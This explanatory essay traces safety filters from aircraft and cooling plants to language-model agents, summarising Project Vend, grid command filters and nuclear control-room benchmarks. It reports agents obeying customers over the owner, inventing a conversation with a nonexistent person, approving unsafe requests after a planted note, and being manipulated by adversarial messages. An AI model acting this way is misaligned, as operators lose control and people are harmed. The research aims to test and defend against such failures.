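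On 10 March 2019, the pilots of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 switched off the same motor, but they were flying too fast to turn the backup hand wheel. The motor then came back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down for the last time. Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS for the crash. American and French investigators agreed it had played a central part but thought the Ethiopian report paid too little attention to the crew's actions, such as leaving the engines at take-off power.

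Boeing prefers limits that pilots can overpower, but MCAS moved a control surface that pilots could not counteract for long with the column alone. To override MCAS, they had to identify the problem within minutes while other warnings sounded.

The American regulator let the aircraft fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed the program. MCAS now compares both sensors and switches itself off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and it can never move the tail further than the pilots can counteract with the column. With only two sensors, a computer can detect a disagreement but can't tell which sensor is wrong, so switching off is sensible, provided the aircraft is safe to fly without the program.

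### The reference governor

Engineers can apply the same idea to almost any plant with a set point by adding a reference governor. This is a command filter that sits between the person and an existing controller. At each step it moves the set point only part of the way towards the person's request:

v(t) = v(t−1) + κ(r − v(t−1))

- r is the set point the person has asked for.
- v(t−1) is the set point the controller is using now, and v(t) is the next one.
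- κ is a fraction between 0 and 1. The governor picks the largest value for which a model of the plant predicts that everything will stay within its limits.

If κ is 1, as it is for safe commands, the person gets exactly what they asked for. If κ is 0, nothing changes.

Suppose a plant with a limit of 100 is running steadily at 80, and someone orders it to go to 110. The plant overshoots by 20 per cent, so a step of 10 briefly raises it by 12. A filter that replaced 110 with 100 would let the plant peak at 104. The governor computes the largest step that keeps the peak within 100, which is 20 / 1.2, or 16.7. It sets v to 96.7, so κ is 16.7 / 30, or 0.56.

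Once the plant has settled at 96.7, the governor can allow another 2.8, which takes the set point to 99.4. Later steps bring it closer to 100, but it never reaches 110. The operator should see both numbers, or they may assume the plant is broken and order 120.

Now suppose the operator switches the order between 110 and 60 every minute, the plant settles within a minute, and its lower limit is 50. From 60, the governor allows a rise to 93.3, with a peak of exactly 100. It passes the order to return to 60 in full, because the plant dips only to 53.3, which is within the limit. The plant then swings between 60 and 93.3 for as long as the operator keeps switching the order.

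No swing breaks a limit, but the plant wears out and spends little time at a level anyone wants. The governor treats each request as genuine and cannot check whether the changes make sense. A rate limit of 5 units a minute would shrink the swings to 5 units. It would also make a real emergency reduction from 80 to 60 take four minutes instead of one, so designers might apply it only to increases, or let the plant move quickly in whichever direction is safer.

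### Control barrier functions

A reference governor changes the set point and leaves the controller to do the rest. A control barrier function works on the action itself, such as how far to open a valve. It is a number, h, that is positive inside the safe range, zero at the edge and negative outside. The rule is that h must not fall too quickly:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

In the same plant, let h be 100 − y, where y is the current value, and let α be 0.1 per minute. The rule then allows y to rise by at most 0.1 × (100 − y) a minute, which is 2 at 80, 0.5 at 95 and 0 at 100. The filter passes any action that obeys this rule and replaces any other with the closest action that does. At 80, for example, it reduces a requested rise of 5 a minute to 2.

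Both methods can come with a mathematical proof that the plant will never leave its safe range, but the proof depends on three conditions.

1. The model has to be right. If the plant really overshoots by 30 per cent, the governor's step of 16.7 takes it to 101.7. Designers can allow for this by assuming 30 per cent from the start, but the first step is then only 15.4.
2. The measurements have to be good. If the sensor reads 5 units too low, the plant reaches 105 when the display shows 100. Qantas 72 and the 737 MAX failed on this condition.
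3. A safe action always has to exist. Consider a car travelling at 30 metres a second towards a wall 100 metres away. With brakes that slow it by 5 metres a second every second, it needs 90 metres to stop. On a wet road that cuts the braking to 3, it needs 150 metres, so it will crash whatever the driver does, although it hasn't yet touched anything.

The third condition means that h should measure the distance left after braking, not the distance to the wall. This condition also explains why a filter must act early. If the plant has settled at 96.7 and a fault lowers its limit to 90, the governor cannot make the plant safe by choosing a smaller step towards 110, because even staying at 96.7 is unsafe. The plant needs a separate fallback that can reduce the set point without an order.

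### Filters for AI agents

Some researchers now want to put such filters around AI systems. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) designed one for agents built on language models. Most existing safeguards for these agents classify each proposed output as safe or unsafe and block the unsafe ones. Pandya and colleagues object that blocking can itself be dangerous, such as when an AI program driving a car towards an obstacle declines to steer.

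Their filter has a monitor that predicts whether an action will lead to harm later, and a fallback that replaces a harmful action with a safer one. It rates each situation by the best outcome still available:

V = the largest value, over all possible plans, of the smallest future safety margin

For example, an AI shopping assistant might have to keep at least $2,000 in its user's account. The balance is $3,000, but the assistant has already ordered goods for $1,500, and the payment will go out before the next salary comes in. If the assistant cannot cancel the order, the balance will fall to $1,500, so V is −$500 even though the balance is still above the minimum today. The monitor should have intervened before the assistant placed the order.

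Nobody can calculate V exactly for an agent that reads and writes text, so Pandya and colleagues trained a model to estimate it by trial and error. They tested the filter in simulations of driving, online shopping and advice to a human driver. It predicted harm more accurately than safeguards trained on labelled text, and it avoided crashes and bankruptcies without making the agents worse at their tasks. The same filter worked on several language models without access to their internal workings.

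This extends the approach well beyond aircraft, but the filter's estimate of V does not come with the proof that an exact calculation would provide. The filter also depends on a text description of the world. If the description leaves out an obstacle, the filter has the same problem as an aircraft with a faulty sensor. Comparing three independent descriptions may also be harder than comparing three airspeed measurements.

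A robot's surroundings keep changing while it computes, so a good decision can be out of date before the robot carries it out, as Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Physical AI*. They treat action limits, monitoring, recovery and human takeover as the main safety mechanisms for robots that learn. A filter that needs several seconds to evaluate an action could protect a shopping assistant, but it would be too slow for a power grid that can split apart in fifteen seconds.

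People also have to define failure for the filter. The shopping filter would protect the user's balance but would not stop the assistant from buying a hundred cheap umbrellas. Similarly, a flood limit on the Californian dams would have allowed a slow, useless release of water.

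## AI control of data-centre cooling and the rules for infrastructure

Servers turn almost all their electricity into heat, so they slow down, switch off or fail if the cooling stops. In 2018 Google gave an AI program direct control of the cooling in several of its data centres. The program could adjust fans, ventilation and other equipment without a person approving each change, but only within limits that the operators set. *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (MIT Technology Review, 2018) reports that Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind, the Google-owned company that helped to build the program, said he knew of no earlier autonomous industrial control system used on that scale.

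### Google's controller

The first version, built in 2016, only gave advice. It cut the energy used for cooling by around 40 per cent, but operators found that carrying out its recommendations took too much effort. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, explain how its successor worked:

1. Every five minutes, a program in the cloud received readings from thousands of sensors.
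2. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature.
3. The program discarded actions that it had little confidence in or that broke the operators' limits. It chose the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use.
4. The data centre's own control system checked that action against a separate set of limits before carrying it out.

The second check could catch an error in the first, but not if the operators had entered the same wrong figure in both.

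Operators' commands took priority over the program's, and operators could leave AI control at any time, which returned the cooling to the conventional rules that had run it before. The system also left AI control automatically if the program broke a limit, and it made the handover gradual to avoid a sudden change in the plant.

Savings grew from 12 per cent at launch to around 30 per cent nine months later. DeepMind had kept the program within a narrow range of conditions, accepting smaller savings in return for safety, and planned to widen the range later.

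### Trials in two commercial plants

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, tested a similar controller on two cooling plants that served other people's buildings. The researchers worked for DeepMind, Google and Trane, which supplies building control systems. One plant cooled several buildings on a university campus, and the other cooled a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

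In each three-month trial, the AI and the ordinary rule-based controller ran the plant on alternate days. The researchers compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. They discarded the first two hours after each switch because the previous controller's decisions were still affecting the plant. If an operator switched controllers every two hours, the plant would therefore never settle.

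The cooling systems used about 9 per cent less energy at the university and 13 per cent less at the complex under the AI than under the rule-based controllers. Engineers had tuned those controllers beforehand, so the savings at a typical plant might be larger. But the trials took place between seasons, and the AI saved less when the weather was hot and the equipment was running near full capacity.

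*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still treats this work as two field experiments rather than a broad and lasting rollout. It doesn't count Google's controller as confirmed reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), because the company may have used a different kind of predictive control. However, Luo and colleagues describe their learning algorithm as similar to Google's.

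### Limits as standing commands

The controller in the trials had to obey 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on the measured results. Each constraint was a command that stayed in force until someone changed it. The controller could guarantee that it met the constraints on actions, such as a cap on a chiller's set point. To meet the constraints on results, such as a maximum water temperature, it had to predict what the plant would do.

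Every five minutes it generated about 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied the constraints on actions. Ten neural networks predicted the results of each combination, and the controller rejected it if

μ + σ > u

- μ is the average of the ten predictions, for example of the highest water temperature over the next 15 minutes.
- σ is their standard deviation, which measures how much they disagree.
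- u is the limit.

If the limit is 45 °F (about 7 °C) and the average prediction is 44.5 °F, adding a standard deviation of 0.3 °F gives 44.8 °F, and the combination passes. With a standard deviation of 0.8 °F, the total is 45.3 °F and the controller rejects it. The controller therefore stayed further from a limit when its predictions were less certain. It usually chose the combination with the best predicted energy use, but about one decision in twenty was an experiment with a promising option whose predictions were less certain.

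This protection depended on the networks accurately predicting how an action would affect the plant. Early versions often ignored the proposed action and predicted the result from current conditions alone. Their predictions looked accurate because the old controller had rarely varied its settings, so the training data gave little evidence of what a change would do. A filter built on such a network could pass a dangerous command because the network predicted the same result for every command. The researchers found the fault by changing one setting at a time, such as the number of chillers, and checking whether the predictions changed as engineers expected.

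The constraints could also be wrong. Building managers could easily judge whether a situation was acceptable, but they had never had to write down every rule in advance. Some limits were so tight that both the AI and the rule-based controller broke them. Others stopped the AI from doing things the rule-based controller did routinely. Luo and colleagues found these problems by comparing the two controllers' decisions, then worked with Trane to relax the limits.

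A limit that is too loose is harder to notice, because it blocks nothing. The researchers found that some sensors used different units from the constraints. If a limit of 45 was meant in Fahrenheit but the sensor reported Celsius, a simple check would accept water at up to 45 °C (113 °F).

The controller also learned to work around faulty sensors. In one case a chiller's thermometer read 2 °F higher than the main sensor, where the limit applied, so the controller set the chiller to 47 °F to make the main sensor read 45 °F. This saved energy safely if the main sensor was right, but if that sensor had been reading 2 °F too low, the controller would have met the written limit while keeping the water too warm.

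Managers could change some of the limits. The networks predicted the plant's temperature rather than whether it would break a particular limit, so the controller could apply a new limit at its next decision without retraining. But the equipment could not always respond as quickly, because each chiller could switch on and off no more than once every two hours. If a manager relaxes the temperature limit at 10:00, the plant turns off a chiller, and the manager restores the old limit at 10:15, the plant may be short of cooling until noon. The two-hour rule protects the chillers from erratic commands, but it can also delay the plant's response when a manager reverses a decision. The trials did not test deliberately erratic changes.

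Sometimes the constraints conflicted and left no permitted action. The AI then handed control back to the rule-based controller, and Trane had to flip a switch before the AI could resume. This meant the AI did not have to choose which instruction to break. But the rule-based controller also broke some constraints, so the handover kept the plant running without settling which manager's requirement mattered more. This was reasonable for a plant that already had a workable fallback. A controller for a grid or an economy would need a fallback that could handle the same conflict.

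### The guidance of December 2025

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives advice on using AI in the technology that monitors and controls physical processes in places such as dams and power stations. Nine agencies from seven countries published it on 3 December 2025, led by CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, and ASD's ACSC, its Australian counterpart. The others included the FBI and agencies from Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand.

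The guidance describes AI that mostly predicts faults, plans maintenance and advises operators. Some local controllers run small, pre-trained models for tasks such as balancing loads. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are typically used on the business side with data exported from the plant.

The agencies warn that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions, because they can invent plausible but false information. They also recommend limiting AI's active control of a plant unless a person is part of the process. Where AI changes how a plant operates, they say operators should add points where a person can intervene, triggered by a safety threshold, a reading from another sensor or a change in the plant's state. They caution that a problem can get worse before the staff notice it.

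Operators should also decide in advance when to return to a non-AI system, for instance when the AI's performance falls below a set level. This fallback can be ordinary automation or manual control. Staff need enough practice to run the fallback, and should know how to check the AI's output against other instruments or their own senses. Logs should record the AI's decisions under its own identity to help investigators tell its commands from a person's.

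CISA and ASD's ACSC prefer systems that send data out of the plant without giving the AI permanent access back in. Google's 2018 design fits poorly with this recommendation because it sent commands from the cloud into the company's data centres every five minutes. An operator following the advice would probably want to run the controller on site.

The guidance is voluntary. It covers errors staff may make in responding to AI, such as relying on it too much, misreading its output, losing their manual skills or becoming overwhelmed by false alarms. It gives no procedure for an AI that receives a mistaken order or conflicting orders.

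The guidance's advice on clear responsibilities could still prevent two managers from setting different temperatures, and its advice on safe operating limits could block an impossible one. But the guidance does not cover what an AI at a Californian dam should do with an authorised, technically safe order to release water that nobody could use.

### Europe's rules for safety components

The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its strictest duties cover only some infrastructure. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) explain in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that the Act classes AI as high-risk when it is a "safety component" in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or supplies of water, gas, heating or electricity. Safety components are those whose failure could endanger people or property and seriously disrupt the service. Their developers must document them, make them robust and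 monitor them after sale, among other duties.

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives the example of an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. A cooling controller in the same building is harder to classify, because its purpose is to save energy but the servers could overheat if it failed. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the Commission's draft guidelines make the category a "narrow gateway," and a system must meet several conditions together to qualify.

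Those guidelines date from 19 May 2026. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* explains that they will not be binding even in their final form, and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, also addresses the meaning of "safety component," so companies cannot rely on older descriptions of the category alone.

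Article 14 of the Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively. They must be able to disregard or reverse a system's output and to stop the system, and they must remain aware of the danger of trusting it too much. The Act does not prohibit fully automated operation. According to Sharma and Pursiainen, oversight can include built-in constraints that the system cannot override, alongside supervisors with suitable training and authority.

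Such constraints are not necessarily hard limits, because an operator may be able to remove a rule that the AI cannot. Article 14 mainly protects people from the machine's mistakes. Article 15 is more relevant to bad commands, because it requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, including those that arise from their interaction with people. However, it does not specify when a system should question or refuse an operator's order.

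These duties do not yet apply to infrastructure. The National Law Review reports that the July amendment moved their start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the same new date for stand-alone high-risk systems. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026.

General grid rules apply whether or not an operator uses AI. For example, an EU operator that let an AI choose its switching actions would still have to account for relevant failures on neighbouring grids. New York's reporting order addresses AI directly, but it does not specify which decisions the AI may take.

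### When the person is the source of the error

All these arrangements rely heavily on a person being able to step in. This helps when the machine is wrong, as on the flight before Lion Air 610, when the crew switched off the motor that kept pushing the nose down. But a mistaken person can also do harm by stepping in, as when Citigroup's trader overrode hundreds of soft warnings.

Sharma and Pursiainen conclude that neither full automation nor simple human override is enough. AI can fail in situations unlike its training data, and stress, too much information and bias impair people's judgement in a crisis. They describe four ways of dividing control, each suited to different tasks. The last column of the table lists what a mistaken human command could do under each arrangement.

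| Person's role | Suggested use | Effect of a mistaken command |
|---|---|---|
| None during routine operation | Balancing a grid within milliseconds | A wrong limit stays in force until someone corrects it |
| Supervises and can take over | Steady operation and predictive maintenance | A wrong override can take effect at once |
| Approves each important action | Restoring supply after a failure | A wrong refusal blocks an action the system needs |
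| Sets goals and limits | Crises and disaster recovery | The AI pursues the wrong goal within its limits |

Whether an override improves safety depends on both how often people catch the AI's mistakes and how often they use the override wrongly. Suppose a cooling controller makes a decision every five minutes, or about 100,000 a year, and 1 in 1,000 is harmful. Without an override, about 100 decisions a year are harmful. An operator who catches 80 per cent of them reduces that to 20. But if the operator also replaces 1 in 500 of the good decisions with a harmful one, that adds about 200, for a total of about 220.

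If every harmful decision does equal damage, the operator must override fewer than about 1 in 1,250 good decisions to improve safety. But if each AI error does ten times as much damage as an operator error, the 80 AI errors that the operator prevents outweigh the 200 wrong overrides.

The harm from a wrong override also depends on what the override does. In Google's data centres, an operator could switch from AI control to conventional rules. If the operator in the example could do only that, and the rules kept the servers safe, the 200 wrong overrides would waste some energy but damage nothing. An override that lets the operator choose any fan speed or water temperature is riskier, because the operator's command may itself be harmful.

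A cooling plant can therefore make it easy to switch to a safe fallback while checking a person's direct commands as strictly as the AI's. Gamble and Gao say that a human override takes priority over the AI's actions, but they don't say whether the local limits also apply to the operator's own commands. Applying them would prevent many mistakes, though some emergencies require an exception. During a fire, for example, staff may need to stop fans that the temperature limits would keep running. A separate fire control could let them stop the fans without letting anyone switch off all the limits at once.

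## Language-model agents under erratic instructions

In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, let Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Claude worked as a language-model agent, an AI system that uses a large language model to take actions through software tools. Operators give a cooling controller its limits as numbers, but Claude took instructions in ordinary language from anyone in the office who messaged it.

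### Customers who asked for discounts

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a shop run by an AI agent nicknamed Claudius. The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and a tablet for payment. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, restocked it and played the part of the wholesaler. Claudius had instructions to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It chose the products, set the prices, ordered stock and answered customers on Slack, the office chat service.

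Almost all the customers worked for Anthropic, and many tried to make Claudius misbehave. One jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, and others then wanted metal cubes too. Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost and sold them at a loss, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. It gave discount codes to people who pleaded for them, let other customers use those codes to bargain, and gave away items from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube.

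The owner's order to make a profit conflicted with the customers' requests for low prices, and Claudius tended to follow whoever had written last. An employee asked why it offered a staff discount when 99 per cent of its customers were staff. Claudius accepted the point, announced that it would end discount codes, and was offering them again within days. The shop's pricing was erratic even though the owner's aim and the customers' aim never changed.

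Anthropic suspects that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests, though it still refused orders for harmful products. It also missed easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind.

Some failures were not caused by bad instructions. On 31 March Claudius invented a conversation with a nonexistent employee of a supplier, and the next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic could not fully explain this behavior.

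### Procedures and a supervising agent

Anthropic then gave the shop newer Claude models, better tools and some AI colleagues. *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic's account of this second phase, reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared. The shop also opened in New York and London.

Claudius now had to research a product's cost and delivery time before quoting a price. Its prices and delivery times increased but became more realistic, and Anthropic counts this requirement among the most effective changes. The inventory system also showed what each item had cost. Claudius still had no way to pay suppliers, so it had to check with a person before every purchase.

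The supervising agent, Seymour Cash, was less successful. It set sales targets, required its approval for every financial decision and banned prices with a profit margin below 50 per cent. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent and giveaways by half. But Seymour also tripled the number of refunds and doubled that of store credits, which cost the shop an item's full price, while discounts cost only part of it. It refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently and approved about eight times as many. Anthropic thinks the shop may have started making money despite Seymour's supervision.

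Both agents ran on the same underlying model, so the supervisor often missed the other agent's mistakes. When an engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to sign it. A colleague had to tell them that a 1958 American law bans trading in onion futures.

An unsupported claim could still mislead Claudius. During a vote on the supervisor's name, an employee claimed to be passing on the votes of a whole part of the company. Claudius accepted this and soon announced that a member of staff had become the real chief executive. The experimenters had to reverse the appointment.

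It is hard to say how much each change helped, because Anthropic made several at once and the customers had also begun to tire of asking for discounts.

### The newsroom trial and later shops

In mid-November 2025 the Wall Street Journal let an AI agent called Claudius run a vending machine in its newsroom. Within days the agent had given away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 it had bought for "marketing purposes," according to the journalist's account in To Vima, a Greek newspaper. The Journal's director of data journalism accused the agent of breaking a made-up company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, and demanded that it stop charging for goods. The agent set every price to zero, according to FlowingData's *AI vending machine gets tested* (2025).

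Toohey (2025), in *AI vending machine lost $1,000 to social engineering*, reports that the business was more than $1,000 in debt after three weeks. The Journal's headline, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, put the loss at hundreds of dollars.

A hard limit in the checkout software could have prevented much of this. If the software had refused any price below what the shop had paid, the agent could not have sold the cubes at a loss or given the snacks away, whatever arguments it was given. The limit would also block a sensible below-cost sale of sandwiches about to expire, so a manager would need a way to lift it for particular items.

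Andon Labs has since opened larger businesses, including a shop in San Francisco on a three-year lease. It put an agent called Luna in charge of the shop, and Luna advertised jobs and interviewed applicants by phone, according to Blooloop's *Andon Market*. Luna manages stock, prices and suppliers, while human staff greet customers and fill the shelves, as Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes. Luna also ordered too many candles, according to the headline of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026).

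At Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, an agent called Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. It then suggested using a high-speed oven, but dropped the idea when the staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. To stop fresh tomatoes spoiling, it bought 22.5 kg of canned ones for sandwiches (Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*). Mona was wrong about the kitchen even though nobody had given it a bad command, and the staff discovered the error only after it had placed the order.

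### Testing a grid action before release

A café can put surplus eggs on a shelf, but a grid operator cannot take back an overload. Rafy (2026), in *TwinGridShield*, therefore puts a command filter between a language-model agent and the grid. The agent can propose to change a generator's output, disconnect a line or cut off some customers. The filter applies the proposal to a computer model of the grid and releases it only if all these conditions hold afterwards:

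- The grid is still in one piece.
- No line carries more than its rating.
- Every generator is within its limits.
- The power cut to customers, and to critical customers in particular, stays within a set allowance.

If any condition fails, the filter does nothing to the grid, lists the limits the action would break, and refers the decision to a person or a separate controller.

Rafy tested the filter in August 2026 on a standard grid model with five generators and 20 lines. The proposals came from a random generator, not a language model. Half of the 1,000 trials represented an agent under attack, and in these the random generator was set to propose something harmful 84 per cent of the time. The filter blocked all 461 harmful proposals across the trials and no safe ones. It took less than half a millisecond in 95 per cent of cases. A filter that only looked for suspicious wording let through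 210 of the 421 harmful proposals in the attacked half.

The filter got a perfect score because Rafy used the same grid model to run it and to decide which actions were harmful, so the test mainly confirms that the software follows its own rule. When the lines' true ratings were 20 per cent lower than the filter assumed, it approved 30 per cent of harmful actions. When measured demand was wrong by up to 20 per cent, it approved 5.6 per cent of them.

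Suppose the model gives a line a rating of 100 MW, its real rating is 80 MW, and an action would raise its flow to 90 MW. The filter approves the action and the line overloads. A safety margin of 20 per cent would prevent this, but it would also block useful flows on every line whose rating was right. An error of this kind occurred in 2006, when E.ON's dispatchers relied on the wrong trip setting.

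Even with correct ratings, the filter would probably have approved E.ON's decision to switch off the line across the Ems. It checks whether the grid is safe after an action, but not whether the grid could then survive the loss of one more component, as the N-1 rule requires. It also checks only one action at a time, so it would pass erratic commands that are each safe on their own.

Checking for further failures takes much more calculation. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on this task using a model grid with 46 lines, which can fail in 1,035 different pairs. An agent may fully check at most 80 pairs before listing the 20 it considers most dangerous. A hidden program then counts as "false-safe" any dangerous pair that the agent left out or listed without checking. This matters because an AI adviser can write a convincing report that the grid is secure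 without having done the calculations.

### When the check shares the agent's data

A filter can also fail because it receives the same wrong measurements as the agent. In *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (November 2026), Xia studied this in a simulated local grid with many solar panels. Solar power raises the voltage nearby, so the grid company caps how much the panels may export. The agent receives requests to lift the cap, which are safe to grant if the voltage stays within 5 per cent of normal.

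Suppose the true voltage is 1.043 times normal, but false data from the solar equipment puts it at 1.030. The request would add 0.012. A filter that uses the same data predicts 1.042, under the limit of 1.05, and approves the request. The voltage rises to 1.055. A filter that reads an independent electricity meter nearby starts from 1.043, predicts 1.055 and blocks the request.

Xia ran 1,654 cases, all deliberately set close to the limit. The false data were designed to get past the usual tests for bad measurements. The last check in the table below also carries out part of the request first and compares the actual rise in voltage with the prediction.

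| Type of check | Unsafe requests approved with false data | Unsafe requests approved with one wrong record | Safe requests rejected when all data are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the agent's data | 95% | 42% | 3% |
| Uses the agent's data with a 1% safety margin | 22% | 0% | 100% |
| Adds independent meters | 3% | 28% | 21% |
| Adds independent meters and a partial trial | 3% | 12% | 22% |

The wrong record in the third column was an honest mistake that listed a solar unit on the wrong one of the grid's three sets of wires. Independent meters helped less here because the company looks up their locations in the same records, so an error in the records can also affect the meter evidence.

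The meter readings were also much more effective when they could override the other data. Xia compared two checks set to reject a similar share of safe requests. The check that blended the readings into the overall estimate of the grid approved 32 per cent of unsafe requests, while the one that tested them directly against the limit approved 8 per cent. The full check approved 3 per cent of unsafe requests in the table, but 20 per cent when an attacker knew how it worked.

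However, more than a fifth of safe requests went to a person for review. All of them were within 1 per cent of the limit, and Xia expects far fewer rejections elsewhere. Reading the meters takes minutes, which is fast enough for a solar export cap but too slow for a grid that is already breaking apart.

### Contradictory orders

Xia also had three Claude models decide on the requests, with access to both the false data and the independent meters. They chose to read the meters in 89 to 100 per cent of cases, and the false data alone never led them to approve an unsafe request in full. Xia then added a note from the company that manages the solar equipment, stating that no verification was necessary. Haiku, the smallest model, approved two of 29 unsafe requests without reading any meter, Sonnet approved one, and Opus, the largest, approved none.

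AI developers try to prevent this by ranking the sources of a model's instructions. In the rankings that OpenAI and Anthropic have published, the developer's rules broadly come first, then the instructions of the business that deploys the model, which Anthropic calls the operator, and then the user's. Text that the model reads while working, such as an email, a database entry or the note about verification, counts as information and has no authority of its own.

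A clear instruction of higher rank did help. When Xia's own instructions told the models how to verify a request, none of them caused a violation in the 87 unsafe cases that combined false data with the contradictory note. But when a record was wrong, some unsafe requests passed the procedure's tests exactly as written. Sonnet caused violations in four of 23 such unsafe cases with the procedure and in one without it, a difference small enough to be chance.

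The ranking is a habit a model learns in training, so it works more like a soft limit than a hard one. It also does not verify who is speaking. The data journalist in the newsroom had only a customer's authority, but the agent obeyed his demand to stop charging as if it came from the owner. Software outside the model could have checked his identity and refused to let a customer change the prices.

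A ranking also does not settle a dispute between people of equal rank. OpenAI's rules generally let a later instruction replace an earlier one from the same level. If two shift managers with the same authority want different voltages, the agent will switch back and forth as each gives a new instruction. A plant would need a further rule, such as keeping the current setting until both managers agree, with an exception for emergencies.

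Improving a check may matter more than making it compulsory. Xia offered Haiku and Sonnet the full independent check as a tool. When it was optional, they used it in 93 and 100 per cent of cases respectively, and requiring it did not reduce violations. Nearly all the remaining violations were errors that the check had missed. A requirement would matter more for an agent that never used an optional check. A simple script that ignored the check approved all 52 unsafe requests that involved false data.

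### A simulated nuclear control room

*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) puts a team of language-model agents in charge of a simulated nuclear power plant. Two agents run the reactor and the turbine, another carries out minor tasks around the plant, a safety adviser reviews decisions, and a senior operator makes the final decisions. The simulation tracks six critical safety functions and ends as soon as the team loses one. A fixed program, rather than another language model, determines when a function is lost.

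A fixed rule, rather than the agents' own judgment, sets how serious each action is, based on the type of action, the equipment involved and the state of the plant. Minor actions go ahead at once, more serious ones need approval from a program that stands in for a human supervisor, and the rule forbids some actions. Outsiders try to mislead the team into unsafe actions over as many as ten messages.

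Lee and colleagues replayed the same 149 recorded sessions against four models, with each model filling all five roles. The teams lost a safety function in 8.7 per cent of sessions with Claude Haiku 4.5, 11.4 per cent with both GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.5, and 12.1 per cent with Gemma 4. These are small models, and larger ones may do better. The replayed messages were also fixed in advance; in separate tests with messages written afresh for each team, GPT-5.4 mini lost a function in 23.7 per cent of sessions and Haiku in 37.5 per cent.

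At least one of the four models failed in 50 of the 149 sessions, but all four never failed in the same session. Lee and colleagues suggest that a panel of different models that acts only if all of them agree could therefore be much safer. If the models failed independently at their observed rates, at least one would fail in about 55 sessions and all four would probably never fail together, so the result is close to what chance would produce. Such a panel is still better than four copies of one model, which would tend to fail together.

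A panel like this would also refuse more of the actions the plant needs. If each model independently refused 5 per cent of necessary actions, the panel would refuse about 19 per cent of them. In an emergency, refusing to start a cooling pump could do as much harm as stopping one.

The extra safeguards were ten rules on matters such as who may approve an action and which procedures it must cite. They had opposite effects on different models. The table shows how often teams lost a safety function when the plant started in normal operation. Each figure is based on 72 sessions.

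| Safeguards | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 38.2% |
| Safety adviser | 18.1% | 33.3% |
| Extra safeguards | 20.8% | 33.3% |
| Extra safeguards and safety adviser | 1.4% | 43.1% |

The adviser ran on the same model as the rest of its team. Haiku's adviser approved many requests that GPT-5.4 mini's adviser vetoed, much as Seymour Cash approved most of what Claudius asked for. Lee and colleagues also think the extra safeguards worked less well for Haiku because it more often wrote its harmful decisions as ordinary prose, which the rules were not built to detect. They ran each model with only one random seed and warn that the largest differences need repeating. Even so, testing the full set of safeguards on GPT-5.4 mini would have given an engineer little reason to expect the result for Haiku.

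### When more operators use AI

A real grid has many operators, and their decisions affect one another. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, a RAND working paper by Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), examines what happens as more operators use AI. In the model, some operators choose how much power to generate and others choose how much demand to serve. Each tries to increase its own payoff, and all incur a penalty if total supply and demand do not match.

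At each step the model picks one operator, which chooses an action a with this probability:

probability of a = exp(T × u(a)) / sum of exp(T × u) over all available actions

Here u is the operator's payoff, and T sets how strongly the operator prefers the best option. If two actions differ by 3 in T × u, the operator picks the worse one about 5 per cent of the time. Operators with AI can choose from every possible action, while the others consider only small changes from what they are already doing. Only this wider choice makes them "AI" operators in the main experiment, and none of them uses a language model.

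Tapia and colleagues ran 50 simulations of 1,000 steps for each number of AI operators. A few AI operators helped the grid reach a total payoff close to the maximum of zero. As their number rose to ten or twelve of each type, more simulations fell to a payoff of around −4.5 million and stayed there.

The cause was an occasional bad choice from the wider range of options. An operator limited to small changes can make only small mistakes, which the next operator can correct, but an AI operator can make a mistake so large that the others may be unable to compensate. If an AI operator has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making such a mistake at each turn, the chance of at least one over 1,000 turns is 22 per cent when AI operators take a quarter of the turns and 63 per cent when they take all of them.

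The working paper suggests that operators without AI struggled because they had too few options to repair a large mistake. RAND's summary for general readers says they struggled to make sense of the others' unexpected moves, but the operators in the model do not try to interpret one another.

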